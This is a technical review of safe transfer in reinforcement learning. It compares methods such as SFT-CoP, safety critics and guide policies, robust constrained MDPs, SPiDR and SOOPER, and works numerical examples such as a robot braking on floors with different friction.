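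The method assumes that some mixture of the old policies already meets the new task's safety limit, but even then its estimate of $\lambda$ can be too low. In the earlier example, where the shortcut fails with probability 0.12, suppose the library contains only the policy that always waits. That policy has no risk, so $\lambda$ stays at 0 and the agent takes the rewarded shortcut at every step. Its discounted risk is 0.219, more than twice the budget of 0.1. Adding a riskier policy to the library would raise the estimate. The paper's error bound doesn't rule out this failure because it limits the loss in a combined score of reward and cost, not the cost itself.

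The experiments used three simulated environments. In Four-Room, a grid world, the agent collects objects and should avoid traps, and the objects' rewards change over 128 successive tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed robot arm learns to reach four positions in turn. In a Safety Gym room, a robot must reach a goal and can earn extra reward from two buttons, one inside a trap. SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures, and its rewards rose over successive tasks. CPO learned each task from scratch and did not have enough time to do so. In Reacher, it needed about 350,000 steps to learn a safe policy, but each task lasted only 100,000.

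In further Four-Room tests, the multiplier $\lambda$ accounted for most of the safety and the library of old policies for most of the reward. Fixing $\lambda$ at 0 or 1 led to more failures than estimating it. An agent that estimated $\lambda$ but didn't combine old policies was about as safe as the full method, but it earned less reward and didn't improve on later tasks. When the researchers switched off random exploration after task 64, failures almost stopped.

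### Variance as a measure of risk

The closest earlier method came from Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*. Instead of a separate cost, they penalise unpredictable rewards:

$$Q_\beta \approx \psi^\top w + \frac{\beta}{2}\, w^\top \Sigma\, w,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the accumulated features and $\beta$, which here sets the attitude to risk, is negative for a cautious agent. With $\beta = -0.1$, a route worth 10 on average with a variance of 50 scores 7.5, so the agent prefers a certain 8.

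Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that generalised policy improvement still works with this score, provided the agent includes risk when it evaluates its old policies on the new task. In their grid example, leaving risk out of this evaluation produces a needlessly risky route, even though both old policies were the best cautious policies for their own tasks. In their version of Four-Room, the cautious agent's failures declined over the tasks, while a risk-neutral agent's rose slightly. In Reacher, they placed most of the hazardous regions around targets the arm hadn't trained on, and the arm learned to hover close to such targets without entering the hazard.

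Variance is a questionable measure of danger, though, because unpredictable rewards increase it too. When the SFT-CoP experiments added objects that gave a reward only 5 per cent of the time, the variance-averse agent left them alone. A trap that always gives the same penalty, however, adds no variance. The main SFT-CoP comparison used such traps, which put the older, variance-averse method at a disadvantage. With traps that triggered at random, the two methods were about equally safe.

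Both methods require every task's reward to be a weighted sum of known features, and SFT-CoP requires the same of the cost. If a new task contains a hazard that isn't reflected in any feature, no choice of weights can represent it. Successor features predict where a policy will lead, so they are valid only under the dynamics in which the agent learned them. SFT-CoP also handles only a finite set of actions, and in Reacher it chose among nine combinations of motor commands.

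### Learning what is bad in every task

Karimpanal and colleagues' method doesn't require a cost function. For each solved task, it measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, relative to the best action's value. It averages these scores over the tasks and multiplies the average by a measure of their consistency between 0 and 1. For example, if walking into a wall scores 0.8 in all three old tasks, and turning left scores 1.5 in one and 0 in the others, the final scores are 0.8 for walking into the wall and about 0.38 for turning left. A threshold of 0.5 then flags only walking into the wall.

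The agent then infers what reward the flagged actions earned in the old tasks and learns a value function from it. While exploring a new task, it usually replaces any action whose value is below the average for that state. Although this knowledge comes from old solutions, the agent uses it to veto actions, as it would use a critic.

The weakness is that an action can be unprofitable in every old task without being dangerous. If all the old goals lay to the east, walking west would look bad even if it were safe. Karimpanal and colleagues also demonstrated transfer to similar environments only with discrete actions.

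### Choosing between a critic and a policy

When a critic rejects every candidate action, SQRL must take the least risky one, whereas a guide can always supply an action itself. The guide's behavior also doesn't depend on the new task's reward, while a critic's estimates become outdated as the policy it rates changes.

But a safe policy doesn't indicate when to use it. SaGui switches to its guide only after a cost occurs, while a critic can trigger the switch before one does. Recovery RL already combines a safe policy with a critic, and Yang and colleagues suggest adding such recovery mechanisms to SaGui. The critic could estimate the risk of taking one action and then handing control to the guide. Because the guide doesn't change, this estimate would remain valid under a new reward as long as the dynamics stay the same. Repeated small risks could still add up, as they did with the shortcut.

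A cautious guide policy can also keep the agent from doing what the task requires. Suppose the only way to the goal crosses a strip of hazardous floor, which incurs a cost of 3 against a budget of 8. Under control-switch, the guide takes over after the first costly step and has no incentive to continue to the goal. The student may therefore never practise the crossing, although the budget allows it. SRATRL's threshold allows more of these attempts, and a critic with a suitable threshold would let the student cross.

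A mistaken critic may allow a dangerous action or block a harmless one, but the student still has to propose the action, whereas a mistaken guide carries out its own actions. A step that steadies a robot on a dry floor may topple it on ice, so Zubia and colleagues train their version of the guide for a range of possible dynamics.

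## What does a change of dynamics do to learned safety?

A wheeled robot drives towards a wall at 3 metres per second and has to stop before it touches the wall. If it brakes as hard as the floor allows, its stopping distance is

$$x = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the friction between wheels and floor, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. With a friction of 0.9 it needs 0.51 metres. With half that friction, 0.45, it needs 1.02 metres.

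Suppose the robot learned about danger on the first floor and now works on the second. Its cost function still holds, because what counts as a collision doesn't depend on the floor. However, a critic trained on the first floor rates a robot 0.8 metres from the wall as safe, although on the second floor it will hit the wall at 1.4 metres per second even under full braking. A safe policy learned on the first floor that brakes at the last moment, 0.51 metres from the wall, will hit it at 2.1 metres per second. A reachability filter makes the same mistake as the critic because its formula contains the old dynamics.

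The critic is wrong only between 0.51 and 1.02 metres from the wall. Further away, the robot is safe on both floors, and closer in, it cannot avoid hitting the wall on either. But if the task rewards the robot for arriving quickly, training will push it towards the limit of what the critic allows, which lies in that band. The band widens with the square of the speed, from 6 centimetres at 1 metre per second to 2 metres at 6 metres per second.

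The direction of the change also matters. With 25 per cent more friction, as in the Minitaur test by Srinivasan and colleagues, a braking vehicle would stop in four fifths of the old distance, so the old critic would merely be too cautious. When friction limits the braking force, mass does not affect the stopping distance, because a heavier robot presses harder on the floor. If the brakes limit the force instead, doubling the mass doubles the stopping distance.

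### How wrong the critic can be

For a fixed policy, we can calculate the largest possible error. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the two dynamics, which is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities they assign to the same set of next states. If $D$ is 0.01, the probability of any outcome at the next step differs by at most one percentage point between the two environments.

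Write $V(s')$ for the critic's value at the next state, averaged over the policy's actions, and $\gamma$ for the safety discount. In any state that isn't already a failure, the true risk in the target differs from the old estimate by

$$Q_{\text{target}} - Q_{\text{pre}} = \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{target}}}\big[V_{\text{target}} - V_{\text{pre}}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{target}}}\big[V_{\text{pre}}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{pre}}}\big[V_{\text{pre}}\big]\Big).$$

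The first expectation is the error that already exists at the next state, so it can't exceed the largest error anywhere, $e$. The other two average the same values under different dynamics. Since the values lie between 0 and 1, these averages differ by at most $D$. Therefore

$$e \le \gamma\,(e + D), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e \le \frac{\gamma D}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $D = 0.01$, the error is at most 0.023 at a discount of 0.7. At a discount of 0.99, the bound is 0.99, which barely constrains a number between 0 and 1.

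This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result about imperfect models. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it exaggerates the error when the discount is high. The argument adds a fresh $D$ at every step, so after 200 steps the two environments would disagree about 200 per cent of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the two environments still agree. Each step preserves at least $1 - D$ of that share, so with $D = 0.01$ at least 37 per cent is left after 100 steps. For a critic with values between 0 and 1, their bound becomes

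$$e \le \frac{\gamma D}{1-\gamma+\gamma D}.$$

This lowers the limit to 0.50 at a discount of 0.99 and hardly changes it at a discount of 0.7. They also prove that no smaller bound holds in general. The bound is exact for a robot that never fell in pre-training but falls with probability 0.01 at every step on the new floor. Its true risk satisfies $R = \gamma(0.01 + 0.99R)$, while the old critic still returns 0.

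### Looking further ahead makes the critic more fragile

The table shows both bounds for $D = 0.01$, along with how far ahead the critic can detect a failure that is certain to happen, at SQRL's threshold of 0.1.

| Safety discount | Furthest certain failure that leads to rejection | Error limit, simple bound | Error limit, tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 steps | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 21 steps | 0.09 | 0.08 |
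| 0.95 | 44 steps | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 229 steps | 0.99 | 0.50 |

SQRL's default discount of 0.7 therefore keeps the critic's error small when the target's dynamics are unfamiliar, but a small error doesn't mean that the robot is safe. At this discount, the robot that falls with probability 0.01 at every step has a true discounted risk of only 0.023, which leaves out most of the danger. Even a critic retrained on the new floor would allow all the robot's actions, although the robot would fall in 99 per cent of 500-step episodes. At a discount of 0.99 the true discounted risk is 0.50, so a retrained critic would flag the danger, but the old critic's estimate would be wrong by the full 0.50.

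An engineer who knew $D$ could allow for the error by lowering the threshold. At a discount of 0.7, rejecting every action with an estimated risk above 0.077 keeps the true risk of the remaining actions below 0.1, provided the policy doesn't change. At a discount of 0.99, the margin of 0.50 is larger than the 0.1 threshold, so even an action with an estimated risk of 0 would be rejected.

Total variation is also a crude measure for physical systems. After braking for a hundredth of a second, the robot approaching the wall moves at 2.91 metres per second on the first floor and 2.96 on the second. These states are almost the same, but if there is no randomness, each has probability 1 on its own floor and 0 on the other, so the distance $D$ is 1, its largest possible value. Measuring how far apart the two states are would be more informative, but the measure would also have to account for how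 abruptly risk changes near the stopping distance.

### Staying within budget under every possible dynamics

Instead of correcting an old estimate, an agent can look for a policy that is safe under a whole uncertainty set. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) proposed combining this idea with a cost budget. The resulting problem, a robust CMDP, is

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

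where $U$ is the uncertainty set, $d$ is the cost budget and $\gamma$ is now the ordinary discount. The policy has to stay within budget under the most dangerous dynamics in the set, and among such policies the agent wants the one with the highest guaranteed reward.

The dynamics that make a policy most dangerous can differ from those that make it least rewarding. A slippery floor may carry a robot into a hazard, while a sticky one mainly slows it down. Ganguly (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, points out that this rules out the familiar shortcut of merging reward and cost into one score and solving for its worst case. His algorithm reduces the worst-case cost while the policy exceeds its cost limit and otherwise increases the worst-case reward. It finds a policy that meets the constraint and is within $\epsilon$ of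 the best one in a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many iterations.

Most methods also assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, which *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines as a set that splits into independent choices for each state. This makes the worst case easier to compute but can also make it unrealistically bad. In the braking example, the worst case could combine good grip far from the wall, which helps the robot build up speed, with a slippery floor close to the wall. That combination is impossible if the whole floor has a single unknown friction.

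A robust CMDP requires the uncertainty set to be known during training. Zubia and colleagues consider the harder case in which the set is unknown during training and the guide can't be trained in the target environment.

### A theorem about a safety margin

Their theorem keeps Yang and colleagues' conditions on the actions, the mapping between states, and the cost budgets, but the dynamics no longer have to match. The uncertainty set only has to be bounded, meaning that some fixed number limits the distance between any two dynamics in it, and the mapping has to preserve this property.

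Under these conditions, there is a margin $\delta$ such that any policy that is safe in the pre-training environment under all dynamics within $\delta$ of the original ones is also safe in the target under all dynamics in the uncertainty set.

To prove it, Zubia and colleagues rewrite each possible target dynamics $P$ in terms of pre-training states, which gives $P^\dagger$. They then set

$$\delta = \max_{P \in U} \lVert P^\dagger - P_{\text{pre}} \rVert.$$

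By construction, all rewritten dynamics lie within $\delta$ of the original, so a policy that is safe throughout that region is safe under each of them. The rest of the proof follows the same steps as Yang and colleagues' proof.

The theorem justifies hardening a guide in advance, but it doesn't help an engineer decide how much hardening is enough, because the margin depends on the uncertainty set, which nobody knows at that stage. The boundedness condition is also weaker than it appears. If we measure distance by total variation, no two dynamics are ever more than 1 apart, so every uncertainty set qualifies. The hard part is then meeting the margin. With a margin of 1, the guide would have to be safe under all conceivable dynamics, including those in which every action leads to a collision.

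Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that a safe policy may not exist if the margin is too large. Even when one exists, it may be of little use. If the friction coefficient could be as low as 0.05, roughly that of wet ice, the robot approaching the wall would need 9.2 metres to stop from 3 metres per second. In a room 5 metres across, a safe policy would have to keep the robot below that speed even when the floor is dry.

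They suggest looking for the largest margin at which a safe policy exists, or settling for a conservative policy that should at least reduce violations. A safe policy is easy to find in their test environments because the robot can always choose an action without cost. But relying on such actions brings back the problem of a guide that stands still. Like Yang and colleagues' theorem, this one covers only a guide that acts alone.

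### Three ways to harden a guide

Zubia and colleagues start from the original SaGui guide, with its bonus for distance, and try to make it robust by disturbing its actions during pre-training. They chose actions because disturbing them consistently gave the best results in preliminary tests. In each of their three methods, a weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the disturbance.

The simplest method adds random noise, so the robot executes a blend of $1 - \alpha$ parts of the guide's action and $\alpha$ parts of a random one. The second replaces the random action with that of an adversary, a policy that trains alongside the guide and tries to maximise the guide's cost. The third leaves the executed action unchanged and gives the guide SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, with weight $\alpha$, so the guide has to learn to stay safe while varying its own actions.

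A disturbed action can resemble a change in the robot's body. A robot with 1.5 times the mass accelerates only two thirds as much under the same force, as if a third of the command were missing. Zero-mean random noise with a weight of 0.29 removes 29 per cent of the command on average. An adversary with the same weight can remove more of the command. If the guide brakes fully and the adversary accelerates fully, the blend is −0.71 + 0.29 = −0.42, or 42 per cent of full braking.

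Disturbing a policy's actions only partly resembles a change of dynamics, however. A heavier robot responds too weakly at every step, whereas random noise varies from step to step, so its effects partly cancel out. An adversary can keep pushing in the harmful direction, but this may also teach the guide to avoid situations that would be harmless in any real target. Earlier research proved that disturbing actions makes a policy robust to some margin $\delta$, but a formula connecting $\alpha$ to $\delta$ exists only for special cases. Zubia and colleagues therefore tried several weights and measured the results.

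A more direct approach would be to vary mass and friction in the simulator, a technique called domain randomisation. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as prone to unsafe behaviour but more practical than provably safe robust methods, which are hard to scale. Zubia and colleagues don't include it in their comparison, which follows from their premise that the uncertainty set is unknown. But an engineer often has a reasonable idea of how heavy a robot's load might be.

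### Sixty-four combinations of mass and friction

The experiments used the Point robot in Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark with navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym. The first environment has one hazard in the centre, the second has five hazards, and the third has eight hazards and eight vases. In the second and third, the obstacles change position every epoch, a training period of 2,000 steps. The robot can also incur a cost from the walls around the area.

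Zubia and colleagues tested each guide under every combination of eight masses and eight friction values, both spaced evenly from half to one and a half times the original. The original mass and friction each fall between two tested values. Friction here means a force that opposes the robot's motion. If this force doesn't depend on mass, a robot with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction coasts three times as far as the original robot.

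At the end of pre-training, most guides were safe and earned similar rewards for distance. The exceptions were those with an entropy weight of 0.1 or more, which didn't learn a proper policy. A test under the original dynamics would have revealed little about which guides were robust, but the guides differed enormously on the grid. The table gives the expected cost of the guides trained with random noise, first for the worst combination and then averaged over all 64.

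| Noise weight | First environment: worst / average | Second: worst / average | Third: worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805 / 317 | 863 / 269 | 537 / 89 |
| 0.06 | 843 / 222 | 353 / 41 | 635 / 131 |
| 0.12 | 874 / 438 | 843 / 179 | 90 / 34 |
| 0.17 | 781 / 151 | 693 / 110 | 725 / 96 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 / 0.2 | 91 / 22 | 286 / 127 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 / 0.1 | 96 / 18 | 859 / 168 |
| 0.35 | 135 / 12 | 272 / 59 | 834 / 190 |
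| Cost budget | 5 | 8 | 25 |

In the first environment, a noise weight of 0.29 reduced the worst-case cost from 805 to 3.2, which is within the budget of 5. In the second, it reduced the cost from 863 to 96, which is still 12 times the budget. In the third, the cost rose from 537 to 859. No guide in the second or third environment met the budget even on average. The comparison with the budget is approximate, because the formal constraint discounts later costs and the paper doesn't specify whether these totals do.

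The adversary gave less extreme results. Its best guides had worst-case costs of 39, 211 and 166 in the three environments, so none stayed within budget, although 166 compares well with the costs of most random-noise guides. The entropy bonus helped little. Raising its weight from near zero to 0.001 increased the worst-case cost in the first environment from 147 to 594 and lowered it slightly in the other two.

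Zubia and colleagues conclude that disturbances generally lower the worst-case cost. Of the 36 random-noise and adversarial guides, 27 had a lower worst-case cost than the undisturbed guide for the same environment. Only two of the 36 met their budget, both in the first environment.

They also warn against using these figures to compare noise levels. The figures come from a single batch of guides, so they reliably show that one guide is more robust than another, but not that its noise weight is the reason. In the third environment, for example, the worst-case cost falls from 635 to 90 and then jumps to 725 as the weight rises from 0.06 to 0.12 to 0.17, and it is hard to think of a mechanism that would make only the middle value work. The rise from 537 to 859 is therefore weak evidence that noise does harm, and the fall from 805 to 3.2 is weak evidence that 0.29 is a good setting.

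The guides with almost no entropy bonus should closely resemble the undisturbed guides in the table above, yet their worst-case costs in the three environments were 147, 669 and 893, compared with 805, 863 and 537. Unless the two sets differed in some other way, chance differences between training runs can change the worst-case cost several-fold.

### A robust guide can be a poor teacher

A guide is meant to protect a student, so Zubia and colleagues also measured the safety jump-start on the same grid. They used one student that learns with SAC, which samples its actions from a learned distribution, and another that learns with DDPG, a related algorithm whose policy always picks the same action in the same state. The DDPG student can get stuck in states from which the guide can't rescue it, so they added strong random noise to its actions.

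The next table compares guides from each environment. A negative jump-start means that the guide made the student's first epoch cheaper.

| Environment and noise weight | Guide's own worst-case cost | Worst jump-start, SAC student | Average jump-start, SAC student | Worst jump-start, DDPG student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 0.23 | 2.3 | +47% | −52% | −71% |
| First, 0.29 | 3.2 | +195% | −19% | −63% |
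| Second, 0.06 | 353 | +51% | −63% | −56% |
| Second, 0.29 | 96 | +86% | −64% | −56% |
| Third, 0.06 | 635 | +19% | −58% | −49% |
| Third, 0.12 | 90 | +65% | −51% | −42% |

The two guides from the first environment had almost equal costs of their own, but with one of them, the SAC student's cost in the first epoch could be nearly three times that of learning without a guide. In the third environment, the guide with a worst-case cost of 635 had a better jump-start than the one with a cost of 90.

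For SAC students, the worst jump-start was positive for all 42 guides that Zubia and colleagues list, including the adversarial and entropy-trained ones. This means each guide raised the cost of the first epoch under at least one combination of mass and friction. Because the worst of 64 noisy measurements tends to be an outlier, they also report the average over the worst tenth, which was positive for every guide too.

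DDPG students almost always benefited, even in the worst case, but they weren't necessarily safer. The jump-start compares each student with a new agent of the same type. A new agent with strong noise in its actions probably accumulates a high cost, which makes the same guide look better by comparison.

An overly cautious guide gives the student little useful experience, which can slow learning, but this doesn't explain why the first epoch has a higher cost than it would without a guide. The control-switch rule may be part of the reason, because the student may already be inside a hazard when the guide takes over. A guide that has learned to keep well away from hazards has had little practice at leaving one, especially with an unfamiliar mass. If the guide stops inside the hazard, it incurs a cost at every remaining step, whereas an untrained student might drift out by chance.

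The wording of the rule doesn't make it entirely clear how long the guide then stays in control. The paper's formula keeps the guide in control until the end. In an earlier version, *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances*, the student takes over again as soon as the current cost is zero. A guide that stops inside a hazard would stay in control under either rule.

In their last experiment, Zubia and colleagues trained three students for 500 epochs in the second environment, with 1.5 times the original mass and half the original friction, the combination that looked hardest for the average guide. One student had the hardened guide, with a noise weight of 0.29, another had a guide trained by Yang and colleagues' original method, and the third learned from scratch. With the hardened guide, the safety jump-start was close to −100 per cent, so the student and guide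 together were safe from the start. This student also earned much more reward early on than the one with the original guide.

The result shows that a fully safe start is possible despite a large change in dynamics, but it comes from one guide under one combination. The same guide's worst jump-start on the grid was −56 per cent with DDPG students and +86 per cent with SAC students, both far from −100 per cent. Either this combination wasn't the worst case for the guide, or the measurement varies a great deal between runs.

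When the guide is tested alone, it starts in ordinary positions, even if the test covers a wide range of masses and frictions. In a real transfer, it takes over at whatever position and speed the student has reached. Preparing the guide for this would mean letting unskilled students bring it into dangerous states during pre-training, under varied dynamics, and training it to recover.

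## How can an agent stay safe when the target's dynamics are unknown?

The robot approaching the wall can avoid a collision without knowing the friction of the floor. It can drive slowly enough to stop on the most slippery floor it might meet, or it can test its brakes early and adjust its speed to the result. The first approach requires a range of possible frictions and makes the robot slower than necessary on floors with good grip. The second requires data from the target task, which the robot has to collect before it knows how to do so safely. Hardening a guide with action noise resembles the first approach, but without a range it is unclear how much noise is enough.

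Both approaches have older versions. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held et al., 2017) limited the torque of a robot's motors until its policy proved safe. A weak motor does less damage in a collision, whatever the dynamics, but it may also be too weak to prevent one. For example, the same limit on the wheeled robot's brakes would lengthen its stopping distance.

CARL (Zhang et al., 2020) pre-trains a model of the dynamics in varied environments. It then plans with this model in the target task, avoiding actions that might turn out badly even if they look good on average. Several newer methods also make the agent more cautious when the dynamics are uncertain, but they estimate the uncertainty in different ways.

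### Why varied training isn't enough

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physics during training. With a cost budget $d$, the usual requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] \le d,$$

where $\xi$ stands for the physical parameters of one simulator, $\mu$ is the distribution from which the engineer draws them, and $C_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's expected discounted cost in that simulator.

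A limit on the average cost across simulators still allows a high cost in one of them. A policy with a safety cost of 2 in nine simulators and 50 in a tenth has an average cost of 6.8, which is within a budget of 8. If the target resembles the tenth simulator, the policy's cost there will be about 50.

A small example from As and colleagues shows that a policy can also be safe in every simulator but unsafe in the target. An agent chooses between two actions, each of which can lead either to a state with both reward and cost or to a state with neither. In every simulator, the riskier action has a 55 per cent chance of reaching the costly state and the safer action has a 50 per cent chance. In the target, the chances are 60 and 55 per cent. If the budget allows a chance of up to 55 per cent, the agent chooses the riskier action because it earns more reward. That choice meets the budget in every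 simulator but exceeds it in the target. Adding more simulators with the same error wouldn't help.

In a simulated race-car task, the team also widened the range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still exceeded its budget in the target.

### Adding a cost where simulators differ

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, keeps domain randomisation but changes the cost. It builds on a bound for the cost in the target:

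$$C_{\text{target}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[C_\xi(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_W(P_\xi, P_{\text{target}})(s,a)\big]\Big].$$

$D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the simulated next states would have to move to match the real ones. The constant $L$ limits how much the expected later cost can change when the state changes by one unit. The inner average is over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the simulator.

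This distance suits the braking robot better than total variation because it treats nearly equal speeds as nearly equal. But $L$ must be finite, so when there is no randomness, the collision cost cannot jump from 0 to 1. With such a jump, a robot that needs 0.51 metres to stop would have a cost of 1 if it started braking one centimetre too late. A cost based on impact energy would rise gradually, in this case to about 2 per cent of the robot's initial energy. In their race-car task, As and colleagues use an energy-based cost for collisions.

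Nobody can measure $D_W$ without data from the target, so SPiDR uses a substitute. At each step of training, it feeds the same state and action into $n$ randomised simulators and measures how much their predictions differ:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a), \qquad v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j}, \ldots, s'_{n,j}\big),$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th component of the next state in simulator $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Any algorithm for CMDPs can then train the policy on $\tilde{c}$ with the original budget.

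Suppose three simulators have frictions of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the robot brakes as hard as it can from 3 metres per second for a tenth of a second. The simulators predict speeds of 2.51, 2.31 and 2.12, with a variance of about 0.026. Multiplying this variance by a $\lambda$ of 40 gives a penalty of about 1, as much as one unsafe step in a task with a 0–1 cost. If the robot brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, all three floors have enough grip, so all three simulators predict 2.6 and there is no penalty. The penalty therefore favours braking early and gently, which works on all three floors.

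But if the target robot's worn brakes can't deliver even 4 metres per second squared, and no simulator includes this fault, the predictions still agree and the penalty stays at zero. The variance can also be high for a harmless reason, because it includes any randomness that all the simulators share.

### What SPiDR guarantees

According to the main theorem, the trained policy is safe in the target if the penalty is at least as large as the true gap term in the bound and some policy can meet the penalised constraint. If the penalty is too large, there may be no such policy, or the agent may avoid areas that are safe but hard to simulate.

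A second theorem connects the true gap to the variance. It assumes that the state space is bounded, that the target is close to the average of the randomised simulators, and that the predicted next states always vary by some minimum amount. The last condition excludes cases like gentle braking, where the predictions are the same. Many real systems are noisy, so As and colleagues consider this condition mild.

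Under these assumptions, a large enough $\lambda$ exists, but engineers can't calculate it without knowing how far the target is from the simulators. In practice, they first record the typical size of $v$ in simulation and pick values of $\lambda$ that make the penalty about as large as an ordinary cost. They then run the policy on the robot with the largest of these values and try smaller ones until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run needs no data from the target, but its safety depends on the engineers' judgement of the simulator. The later runs use target data to recover reward lost to excessive caution.

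### SPiDR in simulation and on two robots

As et al. tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks. In each task, the target environment differed from the training simulators in some property that stayed fixed throughout training.

| Task | Source of cost | What changed only in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Cart swings up a pole | Cart position | Pole length |
| Two-legged walker | Joint speeds | Torso length |
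| Four-legged runner | Joint positions | Torso density, friction, strength of some motors |
| Humanoid walker | Joint positions | Friction, strength of knee motors |
| Point robot reaches goals | Hazards and vases | Mass, damping |
| Race car reaches a goal | Impact energy, leaving the arena | Tyre forces, detailed motor dynamics |

SPiDR stayed within budget on all six tasks over five training runs per task. Plain domain randomisation and training in a single simulator exceeded the budget on all six. RAMU, an earlier robust method, did about as well as SPiDR on the first four tasks, but only SPiDR was safe in the race-car task.

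That task is the hardest test because none of the training simulators modelled the forces between tyres and ground. Since they all shared this error, their disagreement couldn't measure it directly. SPiDR may have succeeded because the simulators' predictions differed most in situations where tyre forces matter, such as fast driving, but the experiment doesn't show whether this is the reason.

The average penalty was at least as large as the actual difference between training and target costs in all six tasks, though for the humanoid the margin was close to zero. In the three tasks where the number of simulators per prediction, $n$, was varied, eight were enough to stay within budget, and using up to 32 added little training time.

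SPiDR also worked with camera images in a version of the pole task. The policy received three small greyscale images, while the penalty used the exact state, which a simulator can supply during training. The policy met its cost limit in the target, and training took about 33 minutes instead of 30.

The first hardware test ran each policy five times on a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The policies from plain domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real car. SPiDR's policies stayed within budget in both settings and earned more reward, because they drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the goal.

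A simpler remedy is to lower the budget during training. For the car, budgets of 7.5 and 0 both reduced the cost on the real system, but not enough. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm didn't find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A lower budget also requires the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR's penalty falls mainly on the states and actions where predictions differ.

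The second robot was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow changing speed and direction commands. It incurred a cost whenever a joint came near the end of its range, because extreme joint angles can make the legs collide. In ten trials per policy, SPiDR again stayed within the cost budget, while plain domain randomisation exceeded it. Both methods lost a similar amount of reward in moving from simulation to the robot. The same pattern appeared when SAC was replaced with PPO, another standard learning algorithm.

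SPiDR's policies completed every Go1 trial without falling, while RAMU's followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. However, RAMU trained in a single simulator with default settings, so much of this difference may come from its lack of randomisation.

### Keeping a cautious policy in reserve

A policy that must be safe under many possible dynamics may be slower than it needs to be in the actual target. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts with a cautious policy, called the prior policy, and trains a better one in the target task, with the prior policy as a fallback. The paper mentions that methods such as SPiDR could supply the prior policy.

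Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic prediction of the cost to come:

$$\Phi_t = \sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\, Q_c^{\text{prior}}(s_t, a_t).$$

The second term predicts the cost if the agent takes the proposed action now and follows the prior policy from then on. If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget $d$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy acts.

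Suppose the budget is 10 and we ignore the discount. The agent has incurred a cost of 4, and the predicted cost for its next action is 5. The total of 9 is below the budget, so the agent goes ahead. Later it has incurred 6 and the prediction is still 5, so the total is 11 and the prior policy takes over. Under SaGui's control-switch rule, by contrast, the agent waits until it incurs its first cost and then hands over control, even if most of the budget remains.

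Only new dynamics can make this prediction outdated, as with a critic that rates a fixed guide, so SOOPER learns a model of the target's dynamics from its own experience. The model is an ensemble of neural networks, and the standard deviation of their predictions, $\sigma_n$, measures the model's uncertainty after $n$ episodes. SOOPER adds $\lambda_{\text{pess}}\lVert\sigma_n\rVert$ to the cost at each step. This penalty resembles SPiDR's, but it shrinks as the agent collects data, so the fallback takes over less often. SPiDR's simulators don't learn from the target, so its penalty stays the same unless an engineer lowers $\lambda$.

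The new policy trains inside the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without consequences. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from then on, so it learns to avoid a takeover when it can do better by itself. It also receives an extra reward for visiting uncertain states, which leads it to collect the data it needs to become less cautious.

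### SOOPER's guarantee and its weak point

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode of training. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly with the state and action, and the noise in the dynamics is Gaussian.
- The target's dynamics always lie within the model's stated uncertainty.
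- The prior policy meets the budget under all the dynamics that initially seem possible.
- From every state, the prior policy costs no more than the best safe policy would.

A second theorem bounds the total reward lost during training, compared with the best safe policy. Under the same conditions and with a suitable class of dynamics, this loss grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Earlier methods with similar guarantees often explored first without regard to the task, and could perform arbitrarily badly until the end.

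The takeover rule counts costs already incurred, but not risks the agent took and survived. It therefore has the same weakness as a fixed risk limit in the earlier shortcut example. With a budget of 0.2 and a prior policy that always waits, the rule allows a shortcut at every step, so the agent will almost certainly fail.

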